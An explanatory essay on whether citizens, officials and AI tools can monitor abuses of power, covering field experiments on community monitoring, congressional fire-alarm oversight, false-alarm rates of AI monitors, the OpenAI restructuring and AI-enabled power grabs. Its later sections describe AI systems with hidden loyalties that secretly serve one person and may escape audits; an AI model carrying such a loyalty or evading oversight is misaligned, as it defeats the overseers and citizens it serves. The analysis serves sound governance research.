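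Officials can weaken public monitoring, as happened with the comment forms. Missing spending fell by roughly five to nine percentage points when schools distributed the forms, but not at all when neighborhood heads did. The comments were also more favorable when the heads distributed the forms, apparently because they had given them to people who supported the project. Unexpectedly, villagers who received forms didn't raise corruption at meetings more often than those who received only invitations, but they more often took serious action, such as replacing a supplier or demanding money back, though this remained rare. Olken suggests that the summaries created common knowledge, a state in which everyone knows something, knows that others know it, and so on. Someone who challenged an official could count on more support once her neighbors knew how many people agreed with her.

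The audits also had weaknesses. Almost a fifth of the money was still missing in villages where officials knew that an inspection was coming. Auditors found problems in 90% of villages, but usually poor paperwork rather than proof of theft. Officials also gave more of the paid jobs to relatives, and the auditors didn't check hiring. Still, an audit cost about $335 and reduced theft by about $468. The effect was strongest where the village head faced an election within two years. Missing spending in those villages fell to about 6%.

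Later research suggests that the prospect of an audit discouraged villagers from monitoring the projects themselves. Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020) reanalyzed Olken's data in a working paper also titled *Monitoring Corruption*, separating the villages that expected an audit from those that didn't. They found that encouraging participation reduced missing spending by eight to ten percentage points where villagers did not expect an audit, and by almost nothing where they did. Without an audit, participation worked about as well as auditing did and was almost three times as cost-effective. Villagers who expected an audit were less likely to attend meetings, speak or raise problems. Gonzalez and colleagues think the most likely reason is that people saw no point in adding their own efforts to an effective audit.

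Splitting the villages this way leaves fairly small groups to compare, so the result is less certain than Olken's main finding about audits. It is more encouraging than that finding about what ordinary people can do when nobody else is responsible, but it also suggests a risk for AI-assisted vigilance. If citizens believe that millions of AI agents are already watching the government, they may stop paying attention, even if the agents are much less reliable than citizens think.

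### Clinics, schools and forests

Much of the optimism about public monitoring comes from Björkman and Svensson's *Power to the People* (2009), which reports an experiment in Uganda. Local organizations held two rounds of village meetings to help people hold their clinics to account. After a year, residents monitored the clinics more, health workers seemed to work harder, and many more people used the clinics. Children weighed more, and deaths among children under five were about a third lower. The research program eventually covered 75 rural clinics, according to *Community-Based Monitoring of Primary Healthcare Providers in Uganda*, a summary by J-PAL, a research center that specializes in such experiments.

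A larger trial about ten years later tried to repeat this as closely as possible. Raffler, Posner and Parkerson (2026), in *Can Citizen Pressure Be Induced to Improve Public Service Provision?*, compared 187 Ugandan health centers, only some of which received a similar program. Organizers showed residents and staff how their center compared with others in the district, helped each group draw up a plan, and then brought them together to agree on what both sides would do. The organizers returned every six months to check progress. The researchers followed 7,288 households and measured the results after 20 months.

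The program did not lead residents to monitor their health centers more, and it did not reduce child deaths overall. It did make care slightly better and patients more satisfied. Health centers were also 5.9 percentage points less likely to run out of important drugs, perhaps because staff ordered them on time or stole fewer of them. Raffler and colleagues attribute these gains to the program's direct effect on health workers, since they found no sign of greater pressure from residents.

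The researchers suggest several reasons for the lack of pressure. A resident who learned that her clinic was performing badly still didn't know whether the staff were lazy or the government had failed to send supplies. If she blamed the staff, she had no obvious way to punish them. District and local health officials could punish them, and care improved almost twice as much where these officials attended the meetings. But the researchers didn't randomly assign officials to meetings, so those places may have differed in other ways.

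An average of 100 people attended the community meetings, but fewer than 20% of households surveyed in the participating villages knew about these or the later meetings with staff. Low awareness can't be the whole explanation, because meetings in the successful earlier experiment also reached only a small minority, with about 150 people attending in areas of 2,500 households. A more important difference may be that health in Uganda had improved between the two experiments. In the later trial, the program did reduce child deaths in the areas where they had been most common, perhaps because a very bad service is easier to improve.

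*Pitfalls of Participatory Programs* (Banerjee and colleagues, 2010) reports a similarly disappointing result from schools in India. The researchers tried to get villagers more involved by telling them about the local education committees, which were supposed to help oversee schools, and in some villages by teaching them to test children's reading. An average of 108 adults attended the meetings in villages of about 360 households, but, as Raffler and colleagues report, fewer than 7% of households in these villages had heard of the committees. Teachers didn't work harder and children didn't learn more at school. In some villages the researchers also trained volunteers to run reading classes outside school. Young people volunteered to teach, and the children who attended learned to read much better. Villagers were willing to help children directly, but they did not change how the schools worked.

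Results were better when communities monitored natural resources. *Adoption of Community Monitoring Improves Common Pool Resource Management Across Contexts* (Slough and colleagues, 2021) reports coordinated trials in six countries that introduced monitoring of forests or water supplies in 400 communities and compared them with 347 others. Most of the 400 adopted regular monitoring. On average, people used somewhat less of the resource, were more knowledgeable, and were more satisfied with how their community managed it. One likely reason is that community members were responsible for much of the overuse, so they could change their own behavior or put pressure on a neighbor without having to influence a distant official.

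### Why some monitoring works

Across these experiments, people were most useful as monitors when they stood to gain personally or could act on what they found. The Indonesian workers wanted their wages, and the young Indian volunteers could teach children themselves. By contrast, villagers did little to stop the theft of gravel, and Ugandan patients could not dismiss a negligent nurse. Invitations and report cards made taking part easier, but that wasn't enough when people expected little to come of it.

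A power grab is more like the theft of gravel than the theft of wages, because the harm is spread across the whole country and a citizen who discovers it has no personal claim to settle. A power grab is also harder to judge. Just as patients couldn't tell laziness from a shortage of supplies, citizens may struggle to tell whether a president has changed the chain of command to prevent a coup or to prepare one. Personal AI could help by comparing the change with earlier practice and the law, but it can't give an ordinary citizen the authority to cancel a contract or dismiss an official.

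These experiments don't rule out effective public monitoring of AI companies or governments. A village has a few thousand people at most, whereas a large country has many journalists, lawyers and activists who already enjoy this work or earn a living from it. The volunteer's dilemma suggests a few of them may be enough. The experiments also measured the average change in a community's behavior, which isn't the best way to find out whether one unusually determined person would uncover a serious abuse. They are stronger evidence that information usually doesn't turn ordinary people into monitors.

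### When official overseers leave it to one another

Assigning the work to official overseers may not solve the problem, because they can also free-ride when several share a responsibility. *Multiple Principals and Oversight of Bureaucratic Policy-Making* (Gailmard, 2009) mathematically models two overseers, such as legislative committees, that can each spend resources to audit the same government agency. Each overseer learns whatever the other discovers.

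Suppose a police committee and a technology committee could each investigate the president's software contract. An investigation costs $100,000 and is certain to reveal the truth, which is worth $60,000 to each committee. One of them should investigate, because the combined benefit of $120,000 exceeds the cost. But neither will, even though they agree about everything, because each weighs the full cost against only its own $60,000 benefit.

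Gailmard also shows that more effective audits can make this worse. Suppose the truth is worth $100,000 to each committee, and an audit costs $23,000 and has a 60% chance of revealing it. If one committee audits, a second audit adds 24 percentage points to the chance of success, because it has a 60% chance of working in the 40% of cases where the first fails. This is worth $24,000 to the second committee, so both audit, and together they have an 84% chance of discovering the truth.

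If AI raises each audit's chance of success to 70% but leaves its cost unchanged, a second audit adds only 21 percentage points. That is worth $21,000, which is less than the audit costs, so one committee stops auditing. The chance of discovery falls from 84% to 70%, even though the tools have improved. The committees are also worse off overall, despite saving the cost of one audit. If AI also reduces the cost to $20,000, both committees will audit again and the chance of discovery will rise to 91%. The effect of better tools therefore depends on whether they make audits cheaper as well as more reliable.

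The model is theoretical, and for some costs it predicts exactly the right amount of oversight. It also includes benefits that only the auditing committee receives, such as favorable publicity for exposing waste, and if these are large enough, they can make an audit worthwhile for one committee alone. If the committees decided jointly, they would count the benefits to both and choose the best number of audits. Telling each committee to care more about oversight doesn't have the same effect, because each audit becomes more valuable to both committees, but the one that pays for it still ignores the benefit to the other.

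## Can citizens rely on alarms raised by others?

Citizens could safely ignore politics most of the time if somebody reliably warned them when it mattered. Legislators have a similar problem, since no member of the US Congress can follow everything done by the many agencies that carry out its laws. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) argued that Congress kept control of the agencies with less effort by letting other people do most of the watching. The paper was replying to many scholars who had concluded, because members couldn't follow all that the agencies did, that Congress had lost control of them.

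### Police patrols and fire alarms

In police-patrol oversight, the overseer carries out routine inspections whether or not anyone has complained. A congressional committee, for example, reads an agency's documents, commissions studies, observes its work and holds hearings. In fire-alarm oversight, the overseer responds to complaints from affected people or groups. Congress still has work to do under this system, but much of it is writing rules that help others watch agencies.

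In *Introduction to the American Political Process*, an MIT lecture summarizing the theory, Magazinnik (2020) says that such rules give outsiders access to information and standing, the legal right to challenge a decision in court. They also make it easier for people with a shared complaint to act together. In the case of the president who uses a software contract to gain personal control of the police's AI systems, a patrol system would have a committee inspect a selection of police contracts every year. Under an alarm system, the law might require the police to publish their contracts and allow a civil liberties group to challenge one in court.

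McCubbins and Schwartz assumed that legislators want to be reelected, so they seek credit and avoid blame. McCubbins's later essay *Abdication or Delegation?* explains why such legislators would prefer alarms to patrols. A patrol takes time, and the trouble it finds may not matter to any voter. A complaint shows that somebody cares, and the legislator who deals with it can claim credit. The people who complain have also done the work of finding the problem.

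His main example of rules that support alarms is the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. Before a federal agency adopts a new policy, it must announce that it is considering the issue, invite comments and let interested parties take part. It must then explain how the evidence supports its decision. Groups that dislike where the agency is heading can therefore alert Congress before the decision is final. McCubbins thinks agencies often behave well even when nobody complains, because officials know that Congress could cut their programs or end their careers.

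This system suits legislators better than it suits the public. McCubbins observes that legislators do not suffer politically when some affected groups fail to comment, because groups too scattered to comment are also unlikely to matter in an election. Congress can also write the rules so that only some groups can afford to take part. For example, the Consumer Product Safety Commission originally had to contract out the writing of its safety rules but did not have enough money to pay for it, so only groups willing to cover the cost themselves took on the work. A power grab harms many unorganized people, so it may go unreported unless it also harms an organized group.

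Someone must also be able to act on an alarm. Congress can overturn an agency's decision by passing a law, but McCubbins points out that the agency is safe if it pleases any one of the House, the Senate or the president, because each can usually block the law. If the president is behind the abuse, he can veto the law, and overriding the veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

### When should an overseer believe a warning?

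An overseer who relies on alarms does not have to keep watch but has to decide whom to believe. Bawn (1994) notes in *Bureaucratic Accountability for Regulatory Decisions* that the groups that raise alarms have something to gain or lose from an agency's decisions, and usually have more extreme preferences than either the agency or Congress. A company that lost the police contract might accuse the winner of helping the president to seize power because it is true, or only because it wants the contract.

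In *Who Controls?*, Lupia and McCubbins (1994) analyze when a legislator can learn from an informant who knows more than she does. They argue that she doesn't have to become an expert as long as she knows enough about the informant's incentives. They identify four conditions that help her, and if all four are absent, the informant can't protect her from a bad decision.

A legislator has more reason to trust an informant's warning if she sees the informant do something costly. If filing a complaint costs $100, anyone who files one must expect to gain at least $100 from it, so she can infer that the matter is not trivial to them. A penalty for lying, such as a fine or a lost reputation, can also help. In the paper's example, the penalty is $10, so an informant who would gain $8 by misleading the legislator will tell the truth, but one who would gain $13 will lie. She can therefore trust the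 warning only if she knows roughly how much the informant would gain by lying.

The third condition is that the informant wants the same outcome as she does, since he then has no reason to mislead her. The last is a chance that somebody will verify his statement. This works best in combination with a penalty. Suppose there is a probability v that the overseer checks a warning before acting on it. A liar gains G if she doesn't check, and pays a penalty F and gains nothing if she does. Lying is then worthwhile if

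(1 − v) × G > v × F

With a gain of $13 and a penalty of $10, making a false accusation stops being worthwhile once the chance of a check exceeds 57%. If there is no penalty, it is worthwhile unless a check is certain.

AI strengthens some of these conditions and weakens others. It makes accusations much easier to verify, since a legislator's assistant can compare one with the contract in seconds. It also makes complaining easier, so a complaint is weaker evidence of how much the sender cares. McCubbins thought the expense of taking part in an agency's proceedings was useful because it showed that a group was serious. An AI agent can write thousands of passionate letters for people who have barely thought about the subject. Overseers may have to rely more on penalties and reputations, which work poorly against anonymous accounts.

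In *Designing Bureaucratic Accountability*, Lupia and McCubbins (1994) model an overseer who can listen to an informant, spend effort finding out the truth directly, or do both. Direct monitoring is the only reliable option when she doesn't know what the informant wants, but they note that it takes time and defeats much of the purpose of delegating the work. If AI makes direct monitoring easy, she can be more suspicious of the people who bring her complaints.

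Even honest alarms can distort decisions. Lohmann and Hopenhayn (1998) argue in *Delegation and the Regulation of Risk* that regulators make biased and inconsistent choices when their political overseers receive only crude signals about complicated matters. For instance, a regulator might hear angry complaints about each dangerous product it approves but almost none about the useful products it delays. It would then have a reason to approve too few, even if every complaint were true.

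### What Congress does with alarms

McCubbins wrote that research had shown alarms to be the most common form of congressional oversight. Later work makes this doubtful. Steven Balla and Christopher Deering, in *Police Patrols and Fire Alarms* (2013), classified committee hearings and found more patrols than alarms. MacDonald and McGrath (2016) also conclude from earlier studies that committees spend considerable resources monitoring agencies. Selin (2023), in *Keeping tabs on the executive*, finds that Congress oversees the executive branch much more often, and in more ways, than scholars had recognized. Legislators apparently have more reasons to patrol than the theory accounts for, which would make oversight less dependent on complaints.

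Someone must also act on an alarm after it is raised. Hall and Miler, in *What Happens After the Alarm?*, studied a fight over air pollution. In late 1996 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed stricter limits on smog and soot, which would help people with asthma and heart disease but impose large costs on industries such as steel and mining. Groups on both sides wanted members of Congress to intervene. But legislators needed detailed knowledge to challenge or defend the EPA credibly, and they had limited staff and many other concerns.

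Hall and Miler interviewed the lobbyists involved and found that, besides complaining, they supplied information and labor, mostly to legislators who already agreed with them. This made it easier for those legislators to intervene, and those who received more help did more. Public interest groups used this strategy successfully, but industry groups had the advantage, and their large campaign contributions did not explain it. Hall and Miler acknowledge that this was a single case, but it suggests that someone who discovers an abuse may also have to help write the questions, letters and speeches that follow. AI could help a small civic group with this work, although its wealthier opponents would have the same tools.

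*Congress in the Administrative State* (Feinstein 2018) provides the best evidence on when Congress responds. Feinstein collected 14,431 "infractions", meaning criticisms of federal agencies in inspectors' reports, official lists of management problems and newspaper editorials. He recorded whether Congress held a hearing on each within a year and whether the same problem appeared in the data again the following year.

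Whether a hearing took place depended partly on politics. A committee can hold a hearing, but only the full Congress can pass a law to punish an agency that refuses to change. Hearings were most likely when the views of Congress, the committee and the agency made such a law a credible threat. A committee may also stay silent to protect an agency it likes. If its members favor a lenient regulator but most of Congress does not, a hearing about the regulator's failures could lead Congress to pass a stricter law than the committee wants.

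When hearings took place, they often helped. Infractions that received one were 18.5% less likely to recur than similar infractions that did not. Agencies committed an average of 656 infractions a year, of which 239 continued or recurred the next year. Feinstein estimates that hearings prevented another 47 from doing so. For example, after faulty Firestone tires were linked to more than a hundred deaths, Congress ordered the federal road safety agency to build a system for detecting defects. The agency delayed until a House subcommittee criticized its administrator at a hearing in 2002, and it completed the first phase nine months later.

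An infraction can also disappear from the data because its critics have stopped raising it, so the figures may overstate how much agencies improved. *Efficacy of Congressional Oversight* (Ban and Hill, 2023) uses a more direct measure, the rate of improper payments, such as unemployment benefits paid to fraudsters. These payments came to $247 billion in the 2022 fiscal year, and members of both parties want fewer of them. Agencies whose officials had to testify about the problem later reduced their rates, but only slightly. Despite two decades of hearings and new laws, the median rate among the programs that had to audit their payments rose from 2.2% in 2005 to 2.7% in 2021.

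The two studies are compatible, because an agency can fix a particular failure that embarrassed it without becoming much better at its job. Feinstein's result about credible threats probably matters more for power grabs, since a president whose party controls Congress may have little to fear from even a well-documented alarm. Many of the infractions in Feinstein's study were also reported by inspectors whose job is to look for problems, so one institution's patrols often provide the alarms that another responds to.

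### Burglar alarms for voters

The sociologist Michael Schudson applied a similar idea to citizens in *The Good Citizen* (1998). He described a "monitorial" citizen, who scans the headlines and is ready to act if something looks wrong. He compared such citizens to parents watching small children at a swimming pool, who may look idle but will jump up if a child is in trouble. Schudson thought the ideal Americans had long admired, an informed citizen who studies every issue before voting, was too demanding.

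In *A New Standard of News Quality* (2003), the political scientist John Zaller argued that news should work like a burglar alarm, interrupting people with dramatic and focused coverage when a problem is urgent. He thought journalists should not expect the public to follow thorough coverage of every important subject. He adapted the alarm idea from McCubbins and Schwartz, putting voters in the place of Congress.

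Lance Bennett replied the same year in *The Burglar Alarm That Just Keeps Ringing*. He argued that much of the news already worked this way, but badly, because journalists sounded too many false alarms and missed serious problems. News organizations profit from attention whether or not the danger is real. During the 1990s, for example, American television news spent more and more time on murder while the murder rate fell. People who hear such alarms every night may come to fear the wrong things or stop listening.

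Personal AI could improve on newspapers, which print the same front page for everyone, by alerting a user only when something affects her or meets a standard she has chosen. But a private notification doesn't create common knowledge as a front page does, which may matter a great deal if she is deciding whether to join a protest.

Political opponents also raise alarms. *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability* (Cameron and Gordon, 2021) distinguishes them from activists, who tend to complain in only one direction, just as students protest grades that are too low but never grades that are too high. A challenger has a strong reason to search the incumbent's record for anything that would upset voters. Cameron and Gordon find that a challenger's warnings can be very informative, especially alongside the incumbent's own statements, but only if voters can verify them with almost no effort. Otherwise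 the incumbent can call them fake, and voters will often ignore them.

Checking alarms raised by others may be one of the best uses of personal AI. A voter who would never search through government contracts might still ask her assistant whether a candidate's accusation about one is true. The candidate has already found the contract, so she only has to think of asking. But the assistant needs access to reliable evidence, and she has to believe its answer. The candidate must also be free to make the accusation, which a president who has escaped the limits on his power may not allow.

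Overseers can stop listening even to an honest source if it raises alarms over minor matters. Cameron and Gordon describe research on American courts, where a judge's dissent can alert the Supreme Court that her colleagues have departed from its doctrine. If she dissents over small matters that the Court would rather leave alone, it may start to ignore her. AI agents could easily make this mistake, since they can raise far more alarms than any judge.

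### Why most alarms about rare abuses are false

Suppose an AI system examines a million government decisions, of which 1 in 10,000 is a real abuse of power. It catches 95% of the abuses and wrongly flags only 1% of the harmless decisions. That means it catches 95 of the 100 abuses but also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless decisions. Only 95 of its 10,094 alarms, or about 0.9%, are for real abuses.

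The general formula is a version of Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change a probability. If p is the share of decisions that are abuses, s is the share of abuses that the system catches and f is the share of harmless decisions that it wrongly flags, then

share of alarms that are real = (p × s) / (p × s + (1 − p) × f)

Because abuses are so rare (p is tiny), the share of alarms that are real depends far more on the false alarm rate, f, than on the share of abuses caught, s. A system that caught every abuse would raise five more real alarms and the same number of false ones, so still only about 1% of its alarms would be real. If s stayed the same but the system wrongly flagged one harmless decision in 10,000, rather than one in 100, almost half of its alarms would be real.

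A second check can improve the results about as much. Suppose another system examines only the decisions that the first one flagged, has the same error rates and makes its mistakes independently. It would confirm about 90 of the 95 real abuses but only about 100 of the 9,999 false alarms. A third such check would leave hardly any false alarms.

| Number of independent checks | Real abuses flagged | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
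|---|---|---|---|
| One | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Two | 90 | 100 | 47% |
| Three | 86 | 1 | 99% |

Each check also rejects some alarms about real abuses, so the number of abuses missed rises from 5 after one check to 14 after three. This may be acceptable for ordinary waste but harder to accept for a power grab, since missing a single attempt could be disastrous. An overseer could keep the rejected alarms and reconsider them if new evidence appeared.

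The calculation depends heavily on the two systems making independent errors. If both make the same error about a legal phrase, the second will repeat the first one's mistake. Suppose half of the 9,999 false alarms come from such shared errors and the second system confirms all of those. About 5,000 false alarms would then remain, and only about 2% of the remaining alarms would be real. Running the same model twice is therefore a poor check. A different model would be better, and a lawyer or an official with access to other evidence would often be better still.

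These numbers determine whether citizens should pay attention. If a public-spirited citizen values an hour of her time at $20 and a genuine warning at $1,000, she should spend an hour on an alarm only if it has at least a 2% chance of being real. Alarms from the single system fall below that threshold, but alarms confirmed by two independent checks are well above it. It would be wasteful for millions of people to investigate the same alarms, so one trusted organization could check them and publish the few that pass.

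Even the first system is valuable to such an organization. Its alarms are almost always false, which makes them useless to a busy citizen, but a professional can use them to choose which decisions to examine. If a person needs ten minutes to examine a decision, examining all one million would take about 167,000 hours, or the working year of more than 80 people. Examining only the 10,094 alarms would take about 1,700 hours, less than one person's working year.

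AI could make police patrols practical where they used to cost too much. Overseers who could once afford to inspect only a sample of contracts could have a machine read every one. This would weaken one of McCubbins's reasons for preferring alarms, the cost of searching, though legislators would still get more credit for solving a problem that voters have complained about. Patrols would also help people who have no lobbyist, because overseers could find their problems without waiting for a complaint.

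Automated patrols require open records, however. A published budget might show that the police bought new software but omit the contract clause that puts the software under the president's control. AI companies also keep much of their work secret, and machines can't flag documents they never receive. Officials can also exploit false alarms. To hide one contract, they could publish hundreds of harmless ones with suspicious wording, so that reviewers run out of time.

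### The campaign against OpenAI's restructuring

A recent attempt to limit OpenAI's power began with complaints from outside the company and ended with conditions set by officials. OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit that promised to develop AI for the benefit of humanity. In 2019 it created a subsidiary that could take money from investors, whose profits were capped, and that remained under the control of the nonprofit's board. In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan to turn the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must also consider a public purpose. The new corporation would control the business, while the nonprofit would own shares in it and run charitable programs.

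OpenAI did this openly, so it was not a secret power grab. But the plan would have removed a check on the leaders of one of the world's most important AI developers, who would no longer have answered to a board with a legal duty to a charitable mission.

Some critics had raised the alarm before the company confirmed its plan. In January 2024 Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, asked California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to investigate whether OpenAI was still acting as a nonprofit should. A coalition of California charities and foundations later urged him to protect the nonprofit's assets. In April 2025, an open letter called *Not For Private Gain* asked Bonta and Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, to stop the plan. Its signatories included former OpenAI employees, legal scholars and the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton.

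OpenAI's competitors complained too. Elon Musk, a co-founder who now owned a rival company, sued OpenAI, and Meta wrote to Bonta to oppose the change. Both would have benefited from delaying OpenAI even if the plan had been harmless, so by Lupia and McCubbins's reasoning their complaints alone were weak evidence against it. The former employees were more credible because they knew the company from the inside and had less obvious reasons to mislead. The officials could also check the main facts in legal documents.

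The critics could not block the plan themselves. In the United States, members of the public usually have no standing to sue over the misuse of a charity's assets, and state attorneys general sue on their behalf. Jennings had authority because OpenAI was incorporated in Delaware, and Bonta because it was based in California and held charitable assets there. Both could demand information the company had not published and go to court.

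In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. It said it made the decision after hearing from civic leaders and talking with the two attorneys general. The attorneys general allowed a revised restructuring to go ahead in October 2025, subject to conditions. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company and kept the power to appoint and remove the company's directors. On matters of safety and security, those directors had to consider the mission rather than shareholders' financial interests. A safety committee of the nonprofit's board could still stop a model's release.

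Critics still had several objections. Removing the cap on investors' profits gave them a larger stake in rapid growth. The foundation and the company had nearly identical boards, so Public Citizen and others doubted that the foundation would ever overrule the business it was supposed to control. The conditions also relied on the attorneys general to keep watching for years after public interest had faded.

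Some groups that raised the alarm also faced legal demands. While defending itself against Musk's lawsuit, OpenAI subpoenaed several nonprofits that had criticized it, demanding documents about their funding and communications. The company said it wanted to find out whether Musk was behind the groups. Some recipients called this intimidation, and even a legitimate legal demand may be expensive for a small organization to answer.

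The campaign probably made a difference, but it is hard to say how much, because Jennings was already reviewing the restructuring in 2024 and OpenAI faced pressure from Musk's lawsuit at the same time. The case also tested only part of what public vigilance requires. Journalists had reported the plan and the company then announced it, so nobody had to discover a hidden abuse. A few dozen organizations and experts could take their complaint to two elected officials who already had the power to intervene, so millions of people did not have to act. Those officials negotiated with OpenAI in private, so the public could judge the final conditions but not what the company had refused to accept.

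## Would a power grab that uses AI be visible from outside?

People can raise an alarm about an abuse only if it leaves traces. Past plots usually left some, because a leader had to recruit officers, officials and financiers, any of whom might talk. Davidson and colleagues describe three dangers: AI workforces loyal to one leader, AI systems with hidden loyalties, and exclusive access to the strongest systems. Each could reduce the number of people who need to know about a plot. All three depend on AI far more capable than what existed in April 2025, when the paper was written, and the two that involve loyalty also depend on armies or governments relying on it. The three differ greatly in how much an outsider could see, and how early.

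### What each route to power would leave behind

An AI workforce that openly obeys one leader would be the easiest to notice. A government can hardly replace thousands of officials or soldiers without budgets, contracts and announcements, and the people who lose their jobs will know. In one scenario from Davidson and colleagues, a popular president announces that AI systems throughout the executive branch must put his directives first, with only minimal checks that they follow the law. The media protest and officials resign, but he goes ahead and the courts allow it. Citizens know about the plan before the systems are in place, but that doesn't prevent it.

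In another scenario, the most important detail may be harder to find. An army buys robots trained to obey both the law and the head of state, with no clear guidance on which comes first when the two conflict. Newspapers might report the purchase without outsiders learning of this gap, which would matter only if the head of state gave an illegal order. The arrangement also has an innocent explanation, because the head of state is often the formal commander of the armed forces and so has a legitimate reason to want their robots to obey him.

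A system with a hidden loyalty appears to serve the institution that uses it while secretly working for somebody else. Outsiders might see nothing unusual until it acted on that loyalty, when it could be too late to respond. Any earlier evidence would be in the system itself and the developer's internal records, which only people with access could examine. In 2025, Davidson and colleagues thought it would be very difficult for anyone to put a hidden loyalty into a prominent AI system without coworkers noticing. That protection weakens as AI takes over the coworkers' jobs. Detection methods will also improve, but nobody knows whether they will improve fast enough. Outside auditors may also have weaker AI than the company they are checking, or too little access to its systems.

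Exclusive access to an AI model would leave plenty of traces, but they would be ambiguous. Outsiders can see when a company delays a model or offers it only to selected customers. They can't tell from this whether the company is protecting the public from a dangerous model or seeking an advantage for itself. They also can't see who inside the company may use the model, or with which safeguards. A chief executive could demand unrestricted access on the grounds that it makes him more productive, and a head of state could cite national security.

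The faster AI improves, the further behind a fixed release delay leaves the public. Suppose a company always releases its models six months after it starts using them itself. If progress becomes four times as fast, that delay will leave the public as far behind as a two-year delay would have before. The company's advantage will have quadrupled, but an outsider who watched only its release policy would see no change.

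### Concentration without a coup

All of these scenarios could end in an act everyone would recognize as a seizure of power, such as robots surrounding the White House. In her interview with Qureshi, Rose Hadshar describes a slower process that might never include such an act. In her illustration, Americans still vote, but small groups within the parties choose the candidates with the help of biased AI systems run by big technology companies. Nobody has a job, so candidates compete to offer better state handouts, and voters go along with this because they are getting richer. A few oligarchs decide foreign policy and shape what people believe.

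Each step toward this outcome could look fairly normal, since parties already use software, companies lobby and governments pay benefits. Hadshar thinks people may struggle to tell ordinary corruption from a permanent shift in power, especially if a war or mass unemployment distracts them. By default, they will also know little about what AI companies' systems can do, how the companies use their computing power and what private deals they make.

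An alarm that looks for suspicious events could miss a gradual power grab. Suppose one company's share of a country's AI computing power grows by one percentage point every three months. In ten years it would rise from 20% to 60% without triggering a monitoring agent set to report jumps of five points or more. An agent that tracked the total share would do better, but its user would still have to decide what share is dangerous, and might find that the law sets no limit.

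A sudden seizure of power is easy to recognize but may become visible only when it is nearly over. Gradual concentration may leave evidence for many years without giving citizens an obvious moment to act. Personal AI could be quite useful against gradual concentration because it can follow hundreds of slow trends that people would find too tedious to track. Citizens would still have to agree on what those trends mean.

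Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* argues, more hopefully, that a better-informed society should be harder to take over, because takeovers typically need secrecy to avoid widespread objection. This is persuasive for a plot with hidden loyalties, but less so for the president who announces his plans or for Hadshar's voters, who like what they are getting.

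### What AI companies keep to themselves

AI companies already have stronger models than the public can use. In August 2026, Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon* described an unreleased Anthropic model that had made substantial progress on a problem related to the Riemann hypothesis, a famous question in mathematics. OpenAI had paused some internal work with Astra, another unreleased model, because of its possible hacking ability. The public knew about both models because the companies chose to talk about them. Anthropic later decided to pause the release of its next model, and a British member of parliament raised the decision with his government in *USA: Anthropic* (Reed and Elmore, 2026).

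A recent investigation of Anthropic shows unusually clearly what outsiders miss. Anthropic gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, extensive access to internal data and staff to study how much the company's own AI was speeding up its research. This matters for exclusive access because a developer whose AI helps to build better AI could pull far ahead of everyone else. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought AI's help with the research probably accounted for most of the acceleration.

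Readers can't check much of the reasoning behind this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that publishing it could help other developers move faster. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed information and whether any findings depended significantly on it. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know roughly how much evidence is missing, which they usually don't when a company writes its own report.

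Someone who looked only at public models might have reached the wrong conclusion about AI progress. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) explains that the released models could fit a pattern of steady progress with one sudden jump. That pattern no longer fits once the data include Anthropic's internal models.

Anthropic's public account was also more reassuring than its private one. In August, the company told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic's best estimate was a speedup of just under twofold. The company said this was more likely too high than too low, but that a speedup above twofold was plausible. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with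 the company that its July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning.

Elected representatives had no better access than other readers. In November, Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons committee on business and science, asked for the full report. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, refused on the company's behalf on December 4 but accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard for others to verify. Byrne (2026) replied under the same title that commercial secrets might be a reason not to publish the material, but did not justify withholding it from a committee that could keep it confidential. He asked for a copy by December 11.

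Nothing in this episode amounts to a power grab. Anthropic invited METR in, and its reason for the redactions is plausible, because publishing details of how to speed up AI research could intensify a race. But a company with worse intentions could give the same reason, and outsiders would have trouble telling the difference. A citizen's AI agent could have read the public report in seconds, but it would have learned no more than she could have by reading it herself.

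### Secret talks and sealed contracts

Secrecy can also surround physically enormous projects. In December 2024, Louisiana Economic Development announced in *Meta Selects Northeast Louisiana* that Meta would build a $10 billion AI data center on a 2,250-acre site in rural Richland Parish. By then, much of the bargaining was over. In April of that year, lawmakers were about to consider a bill. Tan and Farrell report in *How Meta Got Everything It Wanted*, an investigation for *The New York Times*, that Governor Jeff Landry told his revenue secretary to get it passed because they needed it for something else.

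Rewriting that bill was a critical part of nine months of private dealmaking, according to an excerpt from the investigation in NextDraft's *Louisiana Purchase*. Nearly everyone involved agreed to secrecy, including utility executives, the governor's office and a local elected official. According to Platformer, the *Times* found dozens of nondisclosure agreements, sales-tax breaks worth up to $10 billion, and no public meetings before the state announced the deal.

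The reporters interviewed more than 40 people and reviewed corporate, tax and property records to reconstruct what happened. Their investigation appeared in July 2026, about 19 months after the announcement. AI could have shortened the search through the records. It could also have read the bill while lawmakers were debating it. But the text alone probably wouldn't have revealed that Meta's plans depended on the bill, and nondisclosure agreements barred the people who signed them from saying so.

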